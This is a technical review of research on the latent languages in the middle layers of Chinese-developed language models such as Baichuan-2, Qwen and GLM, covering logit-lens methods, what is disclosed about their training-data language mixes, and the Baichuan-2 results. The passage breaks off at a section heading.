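# Latent languages inside Chinese-dominant language models trained from scratch

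## What a latent language is and how the logit lens reads it

A language model's latent language is the language whose words are most probable when researchers decode the model's intermediate layers into its vocabulary. These layers lie between the first few, which encode the input, and the last few, which determine the next token. A token is the unit of text a model works with, which can be a word, part of a word, a Chinese character, or sometimes a single byte. The latent language can differ from both the language of the prompt and the target language, which is the language the prompt requires for the answer.

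Research on latent languages starts with *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). They gave Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, prompts that contained no English and found English words in the middle layers. Findings like theirs underlie the assumption that language models "think" in English, which *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes as widespread.

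English made up 89.70% of Llama-2's training text, so the model's middle layers may favor English simply because it was the majority language. Researchers can't tell from a mostly English model whether this is the cause or whether it is something particular to English, but they might be able to tell from models trained mostly on Chinese. The usual candidates are Baichuan, Qwen and ChatGLM, three Chinese model families trained from scratch, meaning from random weights. Many other Chinese-language models began as English-dominant models and received further training on Chinese text, so any English in their middle layers could come from the original model. Researchers often call the three families Chinese-dominant, meaning that most of their pretraining text is Chinese, though they can seldom cite a disclosed figure.

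### From hidden states to words

All these models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector of $d$ numbers and passes the vector through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token position after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_\ell$. Each layer computes a correction from this hidden state and those of the preceding tokens, and adds it on:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell$$

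The smallest Llama-2 model has 32 layers and $d = 4096$, and the largest has 80 layers and $d = 8192$. Within each model, the vector has the same dimension at every layer, and the logit lens depends on this.

After the last layer the model has to turn a vector into a choice of token. It does so with the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary (32,000 rows in Llama-2) and $d$ columns. Multiplying $W_U$ by the final hidden state gives each token a score, called a logit, which is high when the hidden state points in the same direction as that token's row. The logit lens applies this last step early:

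$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies to its final hidden state before the unembedding. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides the results by their sum. This gives $p_\ell$, a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as decoded from layer $\ell$. At the last layer, $p_\ell$ is the model's output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that the true output comes from $h_\ell$ plus the corrections that the remaining layers will add, and that the lens sets those corrections to zero.

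The lens decodes one token at a time, so words that span several tokens need a workaround. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), its top predictions in early layers are hard to trust, and Belrose and colleagues measured a bias of 4 to 5 bits relative to the final output in most layers of one model, GPT-Neo-2.7B. A decoded word also doesn't show that later layers use it. Testing this requires interventions such as activation patching, in which researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another.

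The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues is better calibrated than the logit lens, but it is arguably the wrong tool for this question. It adds a learned correction for each layer before the unembedding, trained to match the model's final output as closely as possible. If the middle layers represented an answer in English before the model produced it in Chinese, the correction would tend to turn the English into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens for that reason.

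### The experiment on Llama-2

One of their prompts has five lines. The first four each pair a French word with its Chinese translation: "vertu" with 德, "siège" with 座, "neige" with 雪, "montagne" with 山. The fifth gives "fleur", then 中文 ("Chinese"), a colon and an opening quotation mark, and ends there. The correct continuation is 花, which the last layer of the smallest Llama-2 ranks first. Some layers earlier, at the same position, the lens decodes "flower", a word that doesn't appear in the prompt.

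To move from one example to a measurement, Wendler and colleagues needed prompts whose next token was obvious and belonged to only one language. The second condition is hard to meet because a token such as "an" occurs in English, French and German. Chinese helps because many Chinese words are single tokens. The researchers searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with a single-token English translation, which gave them 139 words for their Chinese repetition and cloze tasks. They also built lists of 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, leaving out any word that began with the same token as its English translation.

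The researchers used the words in three tasks. The translation task is the one described above. In the repetition task, the prompt contains pairs of identical words, and the model has to copy the last one. In the cloze task, the model fills in the missing word in a sentence, such as one that describes a flower as something people give as a present and find in gardens. At each layer, the researchers decoded the hidden state of the last prompt token and used the probability of 花 as the probability for Chinese and that of "flower" as the probability for English. The two need not add up to one, because the other tokens in the vocabulary account for the rest.

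On translation into Chinese and on the Chinese cloze task, all three sizes of Llama-2 showed the same pattern. In the first half of the layers, neither the English word nor the Chinese word has any noticeable probability. The decoded distribution there has an entropy of about 14 bits, compared with about 15 for a uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens, so the lens output is close to noise. Around the middle layers, the English word's probability rises steeply and then declines. The Chinese word's probability grows slowly, overtakes the English word's, and rises sharply in the last five layers. In the 80-layer model on the translation task, English takes the lead at about layer 40 and Chinese at about layer 70.

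In the Chinese repetition task, unlike the others, the probability of 花 rose alongside that of "flower" instead of after it. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary explains the difference. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words, and the intermediate English stage looked weaker where the language had tokens of its own. If they are right, a model with more whole Chinese words in its vocabulary might show less English in its middle layers, whatever text it was trained on.

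Beyond Llama-2, the pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B, which is outside the Llama family, and in translation into Estonian, where only one of 99 test words was a single token. These are toy tasks on isolated words, but Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found much the same on running text. They gave Llama-3, which is also English-dominant, 1,000 beginnings of Chinese Wikipedia passages and compared the probabilities of the actual next Chinese token and its English translation. The English translation was more probable from layer 17 until layer 31.

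### A pivot or a concept space

There are two ways to interpret "flower" appearing before 花. One is that the model pivots through English, producing the English word first and then translating it. The other is that the middle layers represent a concept in a space that is not specific to any language, but that lies nearer to English words than to others because the training data contained so much English. On the second reading, the model never represents the word "flower" itself. The lens returns "flower" because it can only return tokens, and that is the one nearest to the concept.

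Wendler and colleagues prefer the second reading, and they support it with a measure they call token energy. It captures how much of a hidden state points towards the token vectors, the rows of the unembedding, and therefore how much of it the lens can see:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat{W}_U h\rVert^2 / \lVert h\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat{W}_U \hat{W}_U^{\top}\rVert_F^2}$$

In this formula, $v$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\hat{W}_U$ is the unembedding matrix with each row scaled to length one. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token vectors. The denominator is the same average among the token vectors, so a value near 1 would mean the hidden state is as close to the tokens as a typical token is. In the largest Llama-2, the energy stays around 20% until layer 70, while English dominates, and rises to about 30% only when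 the Chinese word becomes dominant. The logit lens therefore does not detect most of what the hidden state contains in the middle layers.

That makes a bare pivot (a hidden state that holds an English word and little else) unlikely. It does not establish that the concept space exists, because a hidden state could also have low token energy if it held the English word along with a lot of other information, such as which language to answer in and the format of the prompt. Wendler and colleagues concede that they know little about how the supposed concept space is built, and they still use the word "pivot", but in a weaker sense, for concepts that are biased towards English.

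### What each hypothesis predicts for a Chinese-dominant model

The logit lens can show which language the middle layers are nearest to, but not whether they hold words or concepts. Four outcomes are possible for a model trained mostly on Chinese.

The majority language may anchor the middle layers, in which case they should decode into Chinese. Wu and colleagues state this as a general hypothesis: a model brings all its inputs into one shared space, and the tokens of its dominant language anchor that space. For intermediate layers they expect

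$$p_\ell(t^{\text{dominant}}) > p_\ell(t^{\text{input}})$$

where the two tokens are the same continuation in the dominant language and in the language of the input. The concept-space reading leads to the same expectation, since it traces the pull of English to the amount of English in training. Their own reading of Baichuan-2 fits, with Chinese in the middle even when the input is English.

English may be the latent language even in a model trained on many languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write sentences in several languages and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the decoded layers. For Mandarin, the share ranged from 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B to 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. So a broader training mix weakened the effect, but much of it remained. The three researchers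 hypothesize, however, that models work in a space centred on English "or centered on the main pretraining language", which was also English for the models they tested.

The raw lens may also favour English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three instruments to the same hidden states: the raw lens, the tuned lens, and a method that skips decoding and compares each hidden state with those typical of each language. The raw lens assigned the most probability to English. Their models ranged from English-centric to broadly multilingual, so the size of this bias in a Chinese-dominant model is unknown. Still, some English in the lens's readings of its middle layers would not be surprising even if the model's latent language were Chinese.

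The latent language may instead change with the task. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM-jp, a model trained from scratch on equal parts English and Japanese. In the intermediate layers, Japanese outweighed English when the target language was Chinese, and English outweighed Japanese when it was French. A later paper by the same group, *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports that the source language also matters, with earlier layers leaning towards the latent language that resembles the source and later layers towards the one that resembles the target. If the same holds for a model trained on plenty of both Chinese and English, its intermediate layers should show mostly Chinese when the answer is in Japanese and mostly English when it is in French. Testing such a model on a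 single task would then give a misleading picture of it.

Finally, a model may have no clear latent language at all. Wu and colleagues found no dominant language in the intermediate layers of BLOOM, a model with a fairly balanced training mix, and most of the nearest tokens were symbols without an evident meaning. Yet English and Chinese sentences that translate each other had more similar hidden states in BLOOM than unrelated sentences did, most of all in the middle layers. These results roughly fit a language-agnostic concept representation, a hidden state that carries a meaning the model can express in any of its languages. They are also consistent with the lens simply working badly on BLOOM, which Belrose and colleagues had already listed among the models where it does.

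### Choosing a task that separates them

Suppose a Chinese-dominant model translates "fleur" into Chinese, and the logit lens decodes its middle layers as 花. This is weak evidence of a latent language, because 花 is also the answer, and the model may have reached it early. If the input is Chinese, Chinese characters decoded from the middle layers may instead be left over from the prompt. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

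A cleaner test keeps the suspected latent language out of both the input and the target. The original French-to-Chinese prompts did this for English, which is why "flower" was so striking. Zhong and colleagues had LLM-jp translate between French and Chinese, which kept both Japanese and English out of the task. An equivalent test for a Chinese-dominant model would be translating French into Russian. If 花 appeared in the middle layers as the model translated "fleur" into "цветок", it could not have come from the input or the target. A task entirely in Chinese can show that English is missing from the middle layers, but any Chinese found there might only reflect the language of the task.

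The choice of languages still needs some care. French and English share many spellings, and Zhong and colleagues attribute an apparent excess of English in Lucie-7B, a French-English model, to that overlap. Russian avoids this problem because it uses a different alphabet.

Failing to find English in a model's middle layers does not show that they hold Chinese, which matters for several of the findings about Qwen. *Getting More from Less* (2024), for instance, reports no English latent output in Qwen1.5, but this is compatible with three of the four predictions. The middle layers might hold Chinese, the target language from early on, or symbols of the kind that turned up in BLOOM. A researcher who tracks only the English word and the target word cannot distinguish these cases, because a Chinese word that is neither of the two is counted in the untracked remainder. If the scores are rescaled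 so that the listed languages add up to one, the graph no longer shows that remainder.

Japanese and Chinese share so many characters that *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) sorts decoded tokens only into English and non-English. Some vocabularies also split rarer characters into bytes, and the first byte of 准 is shared by thousands of other characters, many used in Japanese. To address both problems, Zhong and colleagues chose 166 words that Chinese and Japanese write differently, such as 准备 and 準備 ("preparation"), and multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in each word instead of using only the first. With such words, a researcher can identify the language in the middle of a model as Chinese rather than only as non-English.

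## How Chinese the training data of these models is

Researchers need to know a model's majority language to test whether that language anchors its middle layers. Meta published the share of each language in Llama-2's training data. Among the Baichuan, Qwen and GLM models, only GLM-130B, a forerunner of ChatGLM, has a comparable disclosure. It was trained on roughly equal amounts of Chinese and English. The developers of the other models say they used both languages but don't give the proportions. The best indirect evidence suggests that most of Qwen's training data is English.

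### What the developers disclose

Baichuan Inc. trained Baichuan 2 on 2.6 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as it used for Baichuan 1 (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, *Baichuan 2*, 2023). The paper breaks the corpus down by type of content but not by language, so Zhong and colleagues had to print dashes in place of the language shares in their 2025 comparison of models.

Alibaba is just as vague about the language mix in Qwen's training data. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the first generation's data as multilingual, "with a significant portion of the data being in English and Chinese". The team ran language identification on the web pages they collected, so they could presumably have reported the split. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) give the number of languages but not their shares. The Qwen2.5 figures below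 come second-hand from *MultiMed-ST* (2025), a study of medical speech translation.

GLM-130B comes from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's English text came from the Pile, a public collection. The Chinese text came from another collection, WuDaoCorpora, and from forums, encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites that the team crawled itself. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the report on the later models, is less specific. Its abstract describes GLM-4's data as "mostly in Chinese and English", but its section on training data says "mostly English and Chinese", so the order of the names doesn't show which language made up more of the data.

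*How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?* (Wen-Yi, Jo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the technical reports for six open models from Chinese companies. It found that the reports heavily emphasize Mandarin and English and give little information about any other language. The review also supplies the figures for DeepSeek LLM and Yi, two model families often grouped with Qwen and Baichuan.

| Model | Training tokens | Disclosed about languages | Source |
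|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2 | 2.6 trillion | No shares | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen | 2.2 to 3.0 trillion, depending on size | "Significant portion" in English and Chinese; no shares | Bai and colleagues |
| Qwen1.5 | 3 trillion | No shares | *Qwen2 Technical Report* |
| Qwen2 | Over 7 trillion for most sizes | About 30 languages; no shares | *Qwen2 Technical Report* |
| Qwen2.5 | Up to 18 trillion | More than 29 languages; no shares | *MultiMed-ST* |
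| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 119 languages and dialects; no shares | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| GLM-130B | 400 billion | About 200 billion each in Chinese and English | Zeng and colleagues |
| ChatGLM-6B | About 1 trillion | Chinese and English; no shares | Zeng and colleagues |
| GLM-4 | About 10 trillion | Mostly Chinese and English, with a little text from 24 languages; no shares | Zeng and colleagues |
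| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | English and Chinese | Wen-Yi and colleagues |
| Yi | 3.1 trillion | English and Chinese | Wen-Yi and colleagues |

Even a full inventory of a corpus might not reveal the mix a model trained on, because developers can sample some documents more heavily than others. The GLM-4 team gave extra weight to books and Wikipedia, and the Baichuan 2 team scored its documents and sampled them according to the scores.

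A Chinese company would not get mostly Chinese training data by default. According to three of the reports that Wen-Yi and colleagues read, the main source of data was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) sampled 100,000 Common Crawl documents of more than 1,000 characters and found that 43.0% were in English and 4.1% in Chinese. The length cutoff probably removes more Chinese pages than English ones, since Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing. Still, a developer who kept roughly those proportions would train on several times as much English as Chinese.

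The developers do publish their vocabularies. Baichuan 2 has 125,696 tokens, about four times as many as Llama-2, and some are long enough to hold a whole Chinese phrase. Bai and colleagues built Qwen's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens by adding common Chinese characters and words, along with words from other languages, to an existing OpenAI vocabulary. These models therefore differ from Llama-2 in both vocabulary and training text, which complicates any comparison if, as Wendler and colleagues suspected, whole-word Chinese tokens themselves reduce the English in the middle layers.

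### The label "Chinese-dominant"

Without figures, researchers have classified the same models inconsistently. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning of LLMs*, list Chinese as the primary language of Qwen, Baichuan2 and ChatGLM3. Zhong and colleagues put Baichuan2 in a category for models trained on roughly equal amounts of two or more languages, though the same paper leaves its language shares blank. In their earlier 2024 paper, they cited Qwen2 as an example of a model pretrained from scratch on a corpus not dominated by English. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes Qwen2.5 as "grounded primarily in Chinese and English". Takase and Honda, however, count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 among the models with a strong bias towards English.

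Part of the disagreement is about what the label is for. Sun and colleagues wanted to know which prompts work best on what they call Chinese-oriented models. A model can be oriented towards Chinese users even if most of its training text is in English, so the label may suit their purpose. But the hypothesis about latent languages concerns the training text. As a description of that text, the label is wrong for GLM-130B and a guess for every other model in the table.

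### Estimating the mix from generated text

Takase and Honda tried to estimate the mix of languages in the models' training data from the text the models generate. They reasoned that a model should produce each language about as often as that language appeared in its training data. They gave each model only the marker that opens a text, sampled 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens from its unmodified probabilities, and used the language identifier fastText to assign each sequence to a language. Qwen2.5-3B produced 77.7% English and 16.2% Chinese, and Qwen3-4B-Base produced 73.4% English and 22.8% Chinese.

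A validation test compared the method's output for Llama-2 with Meta's published figures for each language's share of the training data. The Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.77 for the 7B model and 0.80 for the 13B model. These results support the method's ranking of languages but not its percentages, because a method could double every minority language's share and still get a perfect score.

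LLM-jp-3, a later version of the Japanese-English model LLM-jp, allows a stricter check of the method. Zhong and colleagues give its training mix as 45.8% English and 48.6% Japanese. The text that Takase and Honda generated from its 1.8B version was 63.4% English and 36.4% Japanese, so the method overestimated the English share and wrongly ranked it above the Japanese share. Source code may be part of the reason, because FastText has to assign every sequence to some language and code is full of English keywords.

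An error of this kind would have to be much larger to hide a Chinese majority in Qwen. In LLM-jp-3, the method inflated the ratio of English to Japanese by a factor of about 1.85. Dividing the Qwen estimates by the same factor still leaves 2.6 times as much English as Chinese in Qwen2.5 and 1.7 times as much in Qwen3. This correction is uncertain because it relies on one Japanese model. The estimates also come from small models, and larger ones may have had different data. For Qwen2, Alibaba trained the smallest model on a separate dataset. But on present evidence, Qwen is more likely to be English-dominant than Chinese-dominant. Takase and Honda did not test Baichuan or GLM models, so there is no such estimate for those models.

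### Accuracy when a model reasons in each language

In an appendix, Takase and Honda also compare how accurately models reason in different languages, and take the results as a sign that models do best when they reason in a language that is frequent in their pretraining text. They used MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in eleven languages. Before each problem, they showed the model six worked examples with solutions in English, Chinese or Japanese, which prompted it to reason in that language whatever the language of the question. Averaged over the eleven languages, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 74.8% when reasoning in English and 78.1% in Chinese, while Qwen3-32B scored 87.7% and 86.4%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 66.2% in English to 54.9% in Chinese.

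That may be true in a loose sense, but accuracy is a poor guide to which language makes up most of the training data. By their own estimate, Qwen2.5 was trained on almost five times as much English as Chinese, yet it is more accurate when it reasons in Chinese. Even on French questions, it scores 82.0% when it reasons in Chinese and 74.8% in English. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the estimated share of Chinese rose, but the advantage of reasoning in Chinese disappeared.

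Post-training could also produce the pattern. Alibaba had already trained both models, after pretraining, to follow instructions and solve problems. If that training included many worked solutions in Chinese, the models might reason well in Chinese whatever the pretraining corpus contained.

The same appendix contains results that bear on this. Other developers have built Japanese models on top of Qwen2.5-32B, by training it on more Japanese text and then on instructions. Takase and Honda tested three of them:

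| Model | Japanese tokens added | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 74.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Bakeneko-32B | 18 billion | 83.6% | 83.5% |
| ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32B | 70 billion | 80.0% | 74.1% |
| ELYZA-Shortcut-Qwen-32B | 20 billion | 63.6% | 69.8% |

All four models share Alibaba's pretraining corpus of up to 18 trillion tokens, and the added Japanese text amounts to less than half a percent of that. Yet the gap between the two languages ranges from a 6.2-point lead for Chinese to a 5.9-point lead for English. It is unclear from the results whether the Japanese text or the instructions caused this variation. Either way, a small amount of later training was enough to change which language led, so the three-point lead for Chinese in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is weak evidence about what Alibaba pretrained it on.

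A more basic problem with inferring the mix from ability is that ability probably depends on how much Chinese a model has seen, not on the share of Chinese in its training. Wen-Yi and colleagues measured the total probability that models assign to the same 997 sentences, translated into each of 18 languages. Six models from Chinese companies, including Qwen1.5 and Baichuan2, did only slightly better in Mandarin than Llama-3 and Mistral. A reading comprehension test showed no clear difference.

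Rough arithmetic suggests that a model can be trained on enough Chinese to be very good at it even when most of its training data is English. Chinese made up 2.6% of the text Llama-3.1 generated for Takase and Honda, and Meta trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens. If Chinese had the same share of the training data, Llama-3.1 was trained on some 390 billion tokens of Chinese, nearly twice as many as GLM-130B, whose training data is half Chinese. The same method gives about 2.9 trillion Chinese tokens for Qwen2.5, more than Baichuan 2's entire training set.

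### LLM-jp as a comparison

The Chinese developers don't disclose their data mixes, so the closest available comparison is LLM-jp, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese. Zhong and colleagues found that its latent language shifted between the two depending on the target language. In repetition and cloze tasks entirely in Japanese, English was almost absent.

The middle layers therefore don't reliably indicate the training mix. If Baichuan-2's middle layers decode into Chinese, for example, its training data could be mostly Chinese or evenly split.

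If a bilingual Chinese-English model behaves like LLM-jp, averaging results over many target languages would show a mixture of latent languages, even if the model strongly favoured one on each task.

A language may not need an equal share of the training data to appear in a model's middle layers. The 2025 paper by Zhong and colleagues includes Jais, a model trained from scratch on 59.0% English and 29.4% Arabic. On Arabic cloze sentences, its middle layers favoured Arabic and showed little English. This is an easy case, because both the input and the answer were in Arabic. Still, Jais's ratio of about two parts English to one part Arabic is close to the corrected estimates of English to Chinese for Qwen, so an English majority in Qwen's training data would not rule out Chinese in its middle layers, at least when the task is in Chinese.

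The amount of English a model is trained on first may also matter. Swallow is Llama-2 trained on a further 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. Zhong and colleagues found both languages in its middle layers, with English generally more prominent. But Llama-2 was first trained on 2 trillion tokens, so Japanese made up only about 4% of Swallow's total training data. English may be more prominent because it came first or simply because there was more of it.

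### The missing evidence on ChatGLM

No published study appears to decode the intermediate layers of ChatGLM or any other GLM model into words. This is an obvious gap, because GLM-130B has open weights and a known language split in its training data, and is the nearest Chinese counterpart to LLM-jp. Researchers would have to adapt the logit lens to study it, because its training objective and layers differ from Llama-2's.

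Unlike Llama-2, which learned to predict the next token at every position in a text, GLM-130B mostly learned to fill in blanks. For 95% of the training tokens, Zeng and colleagues replaced stretches of text with placeholders and had the model regenerate the missing tokens one at a time. The blanks were short and scattered in 30% of these sequences. The other 70% had one long blank at the end, which is closer to ordinary text generation.

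GLM-130B's training objective limits where the logit lens can work. In Llama-2, the final hidden state at every position predicts a token, so researchers can decode any position. GLM-130B is trained to predict tokens only at positions where it fills a blank, so at the word "fleur" in a translation prompt, the unembedding might return nothing meaningful even after the last layer. The experiments of Wendler and colleagues would still work, because they decode only the position from which the model predicts the answer. A researcher could put a blank where the answer belongs and decode its first position.

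In GLM-130B, tokens outside the blanks can also attend to the tokens after them. The hidden state at "fleur" can therefore contain information about the 中文 that follows it in the prompt, which is impossible in Llama-2. If the lens returned Chinese at "fleur", the hidden state might simply reflect the language of the answer. Zeng and colleagues report that GLM-130B performs comparably to GPT-3 with this two-way attention switched off, so the lens could be run that way to check.

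The layers combine differently as well. Where Llama-2 simply adds each layer's correction, GLM-130B uses a scheme called DeepNorm, which enlarges the old hidden state, adds the correction and then normalises the result:

$$h_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(\alpha h_\ell + F_\ell), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{2N}$$

This happens at each attention and feed-forward step. With $N = 70$ layers, $\alpha$ is about 11.8. When the logit lens sets the remaining corrections to zero, a hidden state in Llama-2 stays unchanged until the final normalisation. In GLM-130B, the hidden state would still pass through a normalisation at every remaining step, each with its own learned scaling, and the lens skips all of these. The large $\alpha$ may limit the resulting error, since it makes each correction small relative to the existing hidden state. It is hard to predict how well the lens would work, given that it performs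 badly even on BLOOM, whose layers add their outputs to the hidden state in the ordinary way.

The later GLM models have a different design, and several of them are open. GLM-4-9B might be easier to study, but the language split of its training data is undisclosed. If a study found Chinese in the model's middle layers, we could not tell whether a Chinese majority in the training data was the cause.

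## Language readings over text and images in Baichuan-2

The main evidence that a Chinese-dominant model can have Chinese as its latent language comes from Baichuan-2. When Wu and colleagues gave it English text, its intermediate layers decoded more into Chinese than into English, the reverse of what happens when Llama models process Chinese text. In another study, a version of Baichuan-2 that could process images showed both languages in its later layers when given pictures, with more English than Chinese. The results probably differ partly because the two studies measured language differently.

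### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu and colleagues based their idea on a neuroscience theory that separate brain regions for sight, hearing and other senses all connect to a central hub for meaning. They propose that language models have a similar hub. The early layers bring text in any language, as well as code, images or sound, into one shared space. The middle layers compute in that space, and the last layers turn the result back into words. Alternatively, a model could process each language in its own region of the space.

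The hypothesis makes a prediction about hidden states alone. Take an English sentence $s$, its Chinese translation $s'$ and an unrelated Chinese sentence $u$. If the space is shared, the translation should be closer to $s$ than the unrelated sentence is:

$$\mathrm{sim}(h_\ell(s), h_\ell(s')) > \mathrm{sim}(h_\ell(s), h_\ell(u))$$

The comparison with $u$ is there because a similarity of, say, 0.6 means little by itself in a space with thousands of dimensions.

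Wu and colleagues illustrate the other prediction, that tokens of the dominant language anchor the space, with the unfinished sentence 这篇论文太难 ("This paper is so hard to"). In an English-dominant model, the hidden state at the end of the Chinese phrase should be closer to "write" than to 写 (Chinese for "write"). By the same logic, when a Chinese-dominant model is given the English phrase, the hidden state should be closer to 写.

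The word-by-word test covers only Llama-3. It can't use much of the text, because it needs positions where the next token is a whole Chinese word with a single-token English translation. In 今天是开心的一天 ("Today is a happy day"), only 今天 ("today") qualifies. The Baichuan-2 results rely on a broader measure, which adds up the evidence for each language over the whole vocabulary.

### How the language probability works

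To start the calculation, Wu and colleagues ran each model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, over mC4, a collection of web text divided by language. This gives $p(w \mid z)$, the share of tokens in language $z$ that are $w$.

Bayes' rule then turns this around, from how common a token is in a language to how strongly the token points to that language:

$$p(z \mid w) = \frac{p(w \mid z)\,p(z)}{\sum_{z'} p(w \mid z')\,p(z')}$$

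Here $p(z)$ is the prior, the probability of each language before the token is known. Wu and colleagues made it the same for every language, so it cancels, and a token's weight for a language depends only on the token's relative frequency in each language.

The last step weights each token by its logit-lens probability at the layer in question:

$$p(z \mid h_\ell) = \sum_{w} p(z \mid w)\,p_\ell(w)$$

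The result is the language probability of one hidden state. They average this probability over all token positions in the text, whereas Wendler and colleagues decoded only the last position of each prompt.

Here is an example with two languages, a vocabulary of four tokens, and invented numbers:

| Token | Share of English text | Share of Chinese text | Weight for English | Weight for Chinese | Logit-lens probability |
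|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 花 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| , | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The weight of "flower" for English is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.03) = 0.95. The comma leans towards English because Chinese has a comma of its own. The language probabilities are then

$$p(\text{English} \mid h) = 0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.39$$

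$$p(\text{Chinese} \mid h) = 0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.40 + 0.25 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.20 = 0.61$$

so this hidden state counts as mostly Chinese.

The comma contributes 0.225 of the 0.39 English probability, more than half. If the lens had returned 山 ("mountain") instead of 花, with the same frequencies, the result would still be 0.61. The measure identifies the language of the decoded tokens but not whether they relate to the text.

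The language reading also depends on the prior. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior doesn't match any model's training data, but argue that a realistic one would only strengthen their results, because it would give the dominant language more weight. This argument works for Llama-2, but for Baichuan-2 it assumes that Chinese is the majority language, and Baichuan Inc. has not disclosed how much of the training data is in each language. With a prior of three parts English to one part Chinese, the hidden state in the example would be read as 52% English. Readings over a real vocabulary are probably less sensitive to the prior, because most Chinese characters hardly ever occur in English text, and a moderate change in the prior makes little difference to such tokens.

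### English text in Baichuan-2

Wu and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia. They tested two sizes each of Llama-2 and Llama-3, along with the 7B versions of Baichuan-2 and BLOOM. When the Llama models processed Chinese, English led in the intermediate layers and Chinese only in the final ones. When Baichuan-2 processed English, Chinese led in the early-middle layers and English in the final ones. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language with either input.

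English text is a good test for Baichuan-2 because neither the input nor the expected continuation contains Chinese. The Chinese sentences are much less informative for this model.

At face value, the result also suggests that Chinese is more dominant in Baichuan-2 than either Japanese or English is in LLM-jp, whose middle layers showed almost no English on tasks entirely in Japanese. If an evenly balanced Chinese-English model behaved similarly, it should show little Chinese on English text. The comparison is loose, because Zhong and colleagues used isolated words and single cloze sentences and tracked specific translations, but it favours a Chinese majority in Baichuan-2's training data over an even split.

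The plots run from 0 to 50%, so the leading language apparently never holds more than about half of the probability in any layer. Some of the rest must go to other languages whose web pages contain the same tokens. If "flower" occurred in each of 50 other languages at one-hundredth of its English frequency, those languages would together take a third of its weight. English words appear on web pages in many languages, so the measure may understate English in particular. Chinese shares many characters with Japanese and could lose weight in the same way. Neither effect was large enough to put a third language ahead in Baichuan-2, and BLOOM was the only model in which a language other than English or Chinese ever led.

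A bigger problem is that the measure can lean towards Chinese even when the lens output is noise. If every token in the vocabulary were equally probable, the language probability would be the average weight of all the tokens, so it would depend on how many tokens the vocabulary has for each language. Baichuan-2's vocabulary has far more Chinese words than Llama-2's, so its noise would lean more towards Chinese. If the lens output is close to noise in the first half of Baichuan-2's layers, as it is in Llama-2's, some of the Chinese in its "early-middle layers" may reflect its vocabulary rather than its hidden states. Wu and colleagues plot a random baseline for their word-by-word test on Llama-3 but none for the language probabilities, so it is hard to know how much of the result the vocabulary explains.

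Their Llama-3 results do help evaluate Wendler and colleagues' suspicion about whole-word Chinese tokens. Llama-3 has some of these tokens, such as 今天, but its middle layers still favour English when it processes Chinese. So having some of these tokens is not enough to make Chinese the latent language, though Baichuan-2 may have many more of them.

The word-by-word test would address both the noise and the question of meaning. A researcher could give Baichuan-2 the openings of English Wikipedia passages and compare the probability of the next English word with that of its Chinese translation. If, after "This paper is so hard to", 写 were much more probable than chance and more probable than "write", the vocabulary's overall composition couldn't explain it. Because Baichuan-2 has a large vocabulary, more words should pass the filtering than in Llama-3.

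### Similar hidden states for translations

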